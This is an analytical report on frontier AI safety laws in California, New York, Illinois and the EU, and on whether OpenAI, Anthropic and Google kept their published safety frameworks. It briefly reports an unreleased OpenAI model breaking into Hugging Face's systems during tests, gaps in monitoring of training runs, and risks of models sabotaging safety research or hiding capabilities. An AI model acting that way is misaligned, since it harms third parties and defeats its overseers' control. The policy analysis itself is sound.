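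Repeated violations could increase the total penalty, but the Act doesn't define a single violation, so a court would have to decide how to count them. If a company promised to check its safeguards every week and didn't do so for a year, the attorney general might call this 52 violations and ask for $52 million, which is less than Anthropic's revenue over seven hours. The company would reply that it had committed only one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

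A developer may fear the other consequences of a lawsuit more than the financial penalty. The suit would publicly accuse it of breaking its own safety promises, which could worry business customers, government buyers and investors. It might also help other people sue. The Act leaves remedies under other laws in place, so someone harmed by a model could bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite the broken framework as evidence that the company knew what it should have done.

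It is unclear how effective this pressure is. A factory's neighbours can look up its toxic releases every year, but outsiders can see an AI developer's framework and transparency report and little of the work in between, so many breaches may never become public. Publicity also does nothing to block a model's release. SB 53 provides for fines but gives the attorney general no specific power to ask a judge to keep a dangerous model off the market.

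### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her view that the bill would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

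New York's amended law requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A company that has written a framework for California should therefore be able to use it in New York.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in who administers it. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can make rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will also receive incident reports and enforce some provisions against large developers, while the state's attorney general enforces others, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

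New York's dedicated office could matter more than any difference in wording between its law and California's. In California, the attorney general handles violations, the Office of Emergency Services handles incidents, and the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, but none of them has the job of studying frameworks. New York's office could compare one year's framework with the next, as bank regulators did with living wills, and might use its rules to narrow some of the vague terms the two laws share. It will need staff who understand AI models, and it can't start enforcing the law until January 2027.

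### Illinois and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It follows the same template but restores the requirement, dropped in California, that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. No other state requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also strengthens internal channels for whistleblowers and allows only the state, not local governments, to regulate AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's ban on local rules is narrower and covers only how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

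Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Anthropic brings in $3 million of revenue in about 23 minutes, so the audits are likely to have more effect than the fines.

Developers don't have to begin the audits until 1 January 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duty to have a framework takes effect on the same date, and most other provisions take effect a year earlier. The delay will make little difference to the frameworks, since California already requires them.

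A compliance audit can show that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it may not show whether the test was any good. The auditor may also be lenient, since the developer is paying. Still, from 2028 an outside auditor will have to review what each company did, and a developer with a vague framework may have to explain it to the auditor.

Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, Capitol News Illinois reported (Dougherty, 2026). Few developers could afford to leave a market of that size, and they have little reason to run a different safety programme in each state. Illinois's audits may therefore improve compliance with California's law too, especially if the findings become public.

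A federal law could displace many of these state requirements. All three states let developers meet certain duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California this option applies to incident reports, and only after the Office of Emergency Services has designated the federal standard. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

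### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have sued any developer for a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet.

The absence of lawsuits could mean that the companies are complying. It could also mean that investigations are unfinished, that the attorney general preferred to settle problems privately in the first year, or that nobody in the state government is checking. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so a researcher or rival company that spots a violation can do no more than report it.

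Before the bill passed, the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, estimated that it would need eight staff for this work, including legal secretaries and computer specialists, at a cost of about $2 million a year. It warned that it could not implement the law without extra money. The estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job that the final law gave to the Office of Emergency Services. By comparison, the Federal Reserve assigned 144 people to the plans of 11 banks in 2015. Eight people could read every developer's framework in a few weeks, but finding out whether the companies were following them would take much longer.

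From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both must combine the information and remove names, so the public may learn how many problems developers and their employees reported, but not which companies had them.

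## What AI developers' published frameworks promise and whether they were kept

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so what the law requires of a company depends largely on what it wrote. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say in their frameworks that a model with dangerous enough abilities needs stronger safeguards, but they keep considerable freedom to decide when a model has reached that point and which safeguards are enough. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had crossed one of their most serious thresholds, so outsiders can now compare some of what the companies wrote with what they did.

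### What the companies say they will do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections, including programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. For models that dramatically speed up research, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep complete logs of its critical AI development, and use AI to search them for threats from employees or from the models themselves.

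OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy models that reach the "High" level "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Models that reach the "Critical" level also require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, irrespective of deployment plans".

Google, the third company, released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. On its page about the framework, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, promises to prepare plans that "ensure severe risks are mitigated when such capability levels are attained". According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the main rule is that Google DeepMind cannot broadly deploy a model until an internal body has approved a safety case for it.

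| Framework and threshold | What the company says | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | It will keep or improve its existing protections | Commitment |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration of research | It will complete security projects, log critical work and test its safeguards harder | Mostly goals |
| OpenAI, High | It will deploy only when the risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Assurance |
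| OpenAI, Critical | It will also minimise the risks during development | Assurance |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | An internal body will approve a safety case before broad deployment | Commitment to a procedure |

Anthropic's promise about weapons is a commitment because outsiders can try to get past the classifiers and compare the results with earlier ones. The plans for faster research are mostly goals, which the company does not promise to reach by a particular date. Anthropic calls the goals in its separate safety roadmap "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade its own progress against them.

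OpenAI's clauses sound firmer, but an outsider who knows the release date still cannot tell whether OpenAI had reduced the risks sufficiently, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision had strengthened the requirements for sufficiently reducing risks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed that the new text was better, particularly on the risk of a model misbehaving while the company uses it internally. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that the sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

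Google's rule is definite, since the internal body either approved a safety case or did not. But the same company writes, reviews and accepts the case. The Nimrod's safety case at least had a customer and an independent adviser, although neither stopped it. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement overall but its new governance section thin, and finds "limited external accountability".

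### Who decides, and who can change the rules

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for faster research applies "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. A group of OpenAI's own leaders oversees its framework and recommends which safeguards to require.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. No one else has to agree. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list what has changed. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, it issued five versions.

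Some of the companies' promises also depend on what their rivals do. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a clause in the 2025 revision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all those with similar models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. These terms could prevent a race in which each company lowers its standards to keep up. But the best evidence about a rival's models and safeguards is usually secret, so Anthropic may seldom be able to establish that either condition holds, and it concedes that it will often lack the information.

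Anthropic is much more exact about procedure. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, give the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and protect staff who report breaches. About once a year, it must hire an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures. Anthropic says this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the risk report came out on time without considering whether the risk was acceptable.

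### How researchers have scored the frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies without grading them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said what level of model ability would lead them to pause development.

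A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The novelty of the technology therefore cannot explain all of the shortfall, because at least one developer had already put each of those practices in writing. The remaining 48 points are harder to interpret. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from records of thousands of pumps, but nobody has such records for AI models that evade human control. A numerical risk limit might be false precision of the kind BP put in its spill plan.

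The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Safety frameworks were only one of the six areas graded, so a company could raise its overall grade without improving its framework.

Both sets of scores are out of date for some companies, since Anthropic and Google revised their frameworks in 2026. The scores also don't measure whether a company follows its framework. In the study by Stelling and her co-authors, a company that ignores an excellent framework would score higher than one that follows a modest one.

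### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's list of safeguards, which included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to more advanced capabilities.

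The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's law by leaving out other safeguards that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special protections to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

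OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it called the wording "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously over long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. On that reading, OpenAI didn't have to add the safeguards if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

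The Midas Project's reading is more natural if the framework attaches the safeguards to the cyber rating alone, as Fortune's account suggests. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot work for long without supervision has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But OpenAI should have put that condition in the framework. It instead interpreted its promise when it had to keep it, in a report released with the model, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

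A court might find the question difficult because the company that drafted the framework would also be the defendant. American judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they are more reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. California's law also excuses statements about compliance that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general does not appear to have sued OpenAI, and no official seems to have said which reading is right.

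The dispute could make companies less cautious in rating their models. If OpenAI had waited for definitive evidence, it would not have rated the model High, and the Midas Project would have had a weaker case. A developer that expects such accusations therefore has a reason to demand more proof before declaring that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI's response to its unreleased model Astra is the best evidence that a framework can affect a company's behaviour. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused some work and slowed the model's development, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). It also tested its safeguards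 more heavily and tightened internal handling of the model, according to *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026).

The framework requires safeguards during development once a model "reaches" the Critical level. OpenAI began to act when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, which is earlier than the text strictly requires.

OpenAI was also under pressure because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during internal tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced several changes to its safety practices, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked to both Astra and the breach. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI restricted its research systems' access to outside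 networks and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing power.

California's fines are too small to explain such expensive steps. OpenAI may have acted because it had published a threshold and could not easily ignore it, or because one of its models had just attacked another company. The first announcement concerned only Astra, which OpenAI said had played no part in the breach. This gives some support to the threshold explanation.

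The breach also exposed a weakness in the framework, whose clause on risks during development applies only to models designated as Critical. Astra was the first model to get that designation, so the clause did not cover the model that attacked Hugging Face, even though that model caused harm during development. METR's "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" (October 2026) also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when METR began testing. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

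On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September, and the company released the model that week, about a month after the pause (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

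OpenAI rated the model, delayed it and strengthened its safeguards. It kept its promise if those safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risks before release, but only OpenAI judged whether they did. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's methods at greater length, including isolated environments for research, close monitoring of models in internal use, and systems that block misuse by customers. Such an account shows what kinds of safeguards exist, but not how often they fail.

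In December, the UK AI Security Institute's "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy" reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute considered this evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. But it ran the tests with the safeguards switched off and no one defending the network, so the result shows how much the safeguards matter without showing how well they work.

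### Anthropic and the doubling of progress

The threshold that Anthropic crossed in November concerns the speed of AI research. Anthropic worries that if AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, every other danger will arrive sooner than people can prepare for it. The threshold applies if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also applies if the company were to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly involve automation, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

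The policy gives an example of the doubling. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods, for a 9-fold improvement overall. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Hiring more staff or buying more chips could also speed up progress, but would not count towards the threshold.

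Anthropic's August risk report covered its models up to 15 July. The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that METR, which also read the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Using the numbers in the policy's example, that would be about a 76-fold improvement in a year (9 to the power of 1.97), compared with the 81-fold needed for a doubling.

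*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which partly supports the public wording. But METR suggested that calling the factor roughly two would have told readers more, and this is surely right. "Less than 2" is as true of 1.1 as of 1.97, so a reader of the public report could not tell that the company was almost at the threshold.

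METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had also objected that Anthropic's previous report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it.

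On the same day in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In the policy's example, that range would mean an improvement of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year. With so much uncertainty, the choice between "crossed" and "not crossed" depends heavily on how cautious the decision-maker wants to be.

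Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed within two weeks. In an amended filing for its public share offering on 2 November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company already appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment. On 9 November, Anthropic published a report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model, saying it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

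The last two statements are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations for a good reason. Test scores show how fast research was going when the company built the model, so waiting for them would mean acting late. But an outsider cannot check an expectation, and Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much it expected them to speed up its research.

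What the announcement obliges Anthropic to do is also unclear. The policy requires a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, a lawyer could argue that no outside review is due yet. The promise to delay development if Anthropic is well ahead uses the same term, but it also covers a model the company "will imminently develop". A company acting in good faith would probably arrange the review anyway, because another part of the policy lists it among the steps for this threshold.

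### What outsiders were allowed to see

Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data. Mowshowitz rightly praised the company for this, since an evaluator with such access can discover that a public statement is too weak. But Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's findings, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for a company worried about the pace of AI, although the same redactions would also protect its commercial secrets. Mowshowitz supported a proposal for Congress to demand the full report.

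Terms like these can vary between reviews. For another part of the August report, on the danger that models might work against their users, Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as fairly lightweight because the reviewers saw only the internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Under the stricter full review described in the policy, reviewers may not disclose confidential information, but Anthropic cannot otherwise restrict what they publish.

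Anthropic also admitted in the August report that from May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon classifiers had not run on some 133 million chats involving contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those classifiers were among the main safeguards Anthropic had promised for models at this level. This may not have been a breach, because since 2024 the policy had allowed lighter safeguards for sufficiently trusted users if Anthropic used access controls and monitoring instead. An auditor would have to check whether the contractors qualified and whether anyone was monitoring them.

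The public learned of the gap because the policy requires each report to describe current safeguards and discuss noteworthy departures from earlier descriptions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but came to think they revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. A duty to report on past conduct seems to have achieved something here that a promise about future safeguards had not. But the gap took eleven months to close, and outsiders learned of it about four months after that.

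### Revisions as the thresholds came closer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still centred on a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that under the original policy the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

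Anthropic replaced this promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and to improve transparency. The policy itself gives a more specific reason. If one company paused while its rivals continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now distinguishes what it will do alone from what the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

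This argument is reasonable. If the danger depends on all developers together, one company's pause may reduce it very little, and a company at the frontier may be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it says it would still strongly consider a pause even where its policy does not require one.

The obvious objection is that a promise to stop matters only when stopping hurts the developer, and it hurts mainly because rivals continue. Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The company didn't break the promise, because it withdrew it before a threshold required it to stop, but people who had relied on the promise ended up in much the same position as if it had. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, Anthropic found that carrying out the plan might cost far more than expected, and it was free to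 rewrite the plan.

Several smaller revisions also came shortly before the rules would have applied. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it first put into effect that month. On 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, it revised the research threshold. It clarified that the threshold would not apply if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which "has proven difficult to operationalize".

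The timing looks suspicious, but it could also be innocent, because companies discover that a definition is unclear when they try to apply it, which they do when a model gets close to the threshold. The July version also kept the words "observe or expect", under which Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later. If the company had wanted only to avoid that declaration, it could have deleted "or expect".

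OpenAI began rewriting its whole framework in August 2026, as its models approached the highest levels. Google DeepMind had both strengthened and weakened its framework. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels alongside the critical ones, according to an updated announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025), and Frontier Risk considers this one of the main improvements. So a revision near a threshold does not have to weaken the rules. Outsiders need to know whether the old wording would have required something that the new wording does not, and the companies' lists of changes do not always make this clear.

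### Whether the law discourages precise promises

The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how the threat of fines could lead developers to write vaguer frameworks. The Midas Project had grounds for its accusation because OpenAI's framework named particular safeguards. The words "sufficiently minimized" would hardly have supported the same accusation.

The companies have also separated some of their legal duties from their voluntary policies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements, including California's. It covers risk assessment, security, incidents and outside experts, while the older framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic says that its policy may satisfy some regulations, and that it will deal with stricter or different ones in separate compliance documents.

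Companies have sensible reasons to separate the two documents, since laws define catastrophic risk differently and a company may not want to rebuild its safety policy around each definition. But the separation could weaken enforcement. California's fine for breaking a framework applies to the framework that the Act requires. If a court decided that this meant only the compliance document, a company could put its ambitious promises in the other document and break them without facing that fine. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still cover both documents.

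The trend towards looser promises began before Newsom signed California's law in September 2025. Anthropic made its evaluation methods less prescriptive in October 2024, and OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025. Companies could already see regulation coming, since the legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, but they had other reasons to want flexibility. Anthropic made its largest change less than eight weeks after the law took effect, but it cited competition as the reason, and competition alone could explain the change.

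Companies also kept making precise promises once the law applied. In July 2026 Anthropic committed to showing its full risk reports to at least 200 employees and to disclosing when it redacts the public versions. Keeping these promises costs little and is entirely within the company's control. The promises that became less definite were mostly about stopping work or reaching a given level of safety, which can cost a great deal and may be impossible. This pattern would probably exist without any law, though a fine could strengthen it. To measure the law's effect, a researcher would need to compare how developers above and below its revenue threshold changed their frameworks after it took effect.

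Securities law gives companies a different incentive, because investors can sue a company that sells them shares without disclosing an important risk. Anthropic warned in its first filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. In a third version it announced that it had met its threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies often list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warnings can be as uninformative as any assurance. This warning was specific and gave the public information that the August report had not.

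## The European Union's safety frameworks and model reports for AI

In the European Union, AI developers give their fullest account of their safety work to a regulator. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice send the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand further information, test the models itself and, in some circumstances, order changes.

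### The Act's duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". A systemic risk comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

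Under *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

The safety framework comes from the Code of Practice and isn't mentioned in Article 55. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, breaks the Act's four duties down into detailed promises about documents, tests and deadlines. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so it has to explain how it manages these risks either way.

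### What a signature proves

To sign the Code, a company submits a form signed by a senior executive. The form shows only that the company intends to follow the Code. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. A formal European technical standard would carry more legal weight, because the Act presumes that a company meeting such a standard complies with the duties the standard covers.

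Signing mainly affects how the Office treats a company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that hasn't signed must report its own measures and explain why they are enough, for example by comparing them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

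By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, having objected to the copyright rules as overreach. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

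### What companies file and when

A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. For signatories, the Code then sets these deadlines:

| What the company does | Deadline | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves its safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release | None |
| Sends the Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of approving it | None |
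| Sends the Office a model report | By the day of release | Up to 15 business days later, if the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updates the report on its most capable models | At least every six months | The model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is no riskier than an accepted one |
| Reviews its framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | None |
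| Reports a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved | "Exceptional circumstances" |

The time allowed for an incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. A company doesn't have to file a separate report for a near miss, but it may have to review its framework or update its model report after one.

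The Office doesn't approve either document before release. It will normally have had the framework for at least a week by then, but it may not receive the model report until the day of release. If the company uses the 15-day extension, the full test results can arrive three weeks later, but the interim report must still explain why the company considers the risk acceptable.

If a company deliberately changes a released model enough to undermine that explanation, it has to reassess the risks and update the report before customers get the new version.

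In its yearly review, the company must list every time it failed to follow its framework and explain why. This is a performance review that the company carries out on itself. The Code doesn't expressly require the company to send the results to the Office, but the Office could ask for them.

### Showing that a risk is acceptable

Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

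The company itself decides what counts as acceptable. Suppose its framework sets a capability threshold for cyberattack risk at which a model can break into a well-defended network without human help in 10% of attempts (an invented figure). The Code requires the thresholds to be measurable and to include at least one that the model hasn't reached.

The company then tests the model 200 times, and the model succeeds four times, or 2%. For the tests to count under the Code, the testers must match the skill and tools of likely attackers and guard against the model hiding its abilities. The company must also leave a safety margin, because the testers may have missed something or customers may find ways to make the model more capable. It might treat 5% as its limit.

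The model's success rate is below 5%, but that doesn't yet show that the risk is acceptable. The company has to explain how a success rate in a simulation relates to harm in the world. The harm depends on how many people would try such attacks, how many networks are as well defended as the simulated one, and how much damage a break-in would cause. The Code therefore requires the company to model how the harm could occur and to estimate its probability and severity.

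The model report sets out this argument and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. It must contain all relevant test results, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and describe the safeguards' limitations. The company must also include at least five randomly chosen examples from each test, so that the Office can see what the model did.

Both the company's own staff and qualified outsiders must evaluate the model. The outsiders can't depend on the company financially. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. It can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

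### How a weak report could pass

The company in the example could meet the formal requirements of these rules with a poor argument. If its next model succeeded in 12% of attempts, the company could add a threshold at 50% and report that the model was well below it. The Code requires a justification for the new threshold, but the company could give only general statements about its careful procedures. It could also estimate the risk in a single word, since the Code lists "moderate" as an example.

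Five examples per test are also too few to reveal occasional errors. If the company's automatic scoring wrongly recorded a successful attack as a failure in 2% of runs, there would be about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that five random examples would all miss the mistake. The Office would need 149 examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It is entitled to ask for more, but it would do so only if it suspected a problem or asked routinely.

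A company can skip outside evaluation if it starts looking early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call lasting 20 business days. Without an outside evaluation, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty, but it decides how much.

A company can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model released before the Code was published can serve as the reference, even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. However, the new model can't score materially higher than the reference on general or dangerous abilities, so this exception should rarely apply to a company's most advanced releases.

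Companies don't have to draft their frameworks from scratch. METR (2025) published an example with sections on most of the subjects in the Code and gave up its copyright, so anyone can copy it. This could save a smaller developer a lot of work, but it also means that a complete set of headings is poor evidence that a company has thought about its own models.

The Code makes some kinds of empty report harder to write. It requires a "state-of-the-art" framework and defines this as going beyond accepted best practice, so a company can't defend an outdated test by saying that its competitors use it too. A company that names the conditions under which its argument would fail also gives the Office something to check later. A report that said only that new evidence might change the conclusion would be easy to recognise as evasive.

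### What the Office can do with a filing

The Office can demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint outside experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code.

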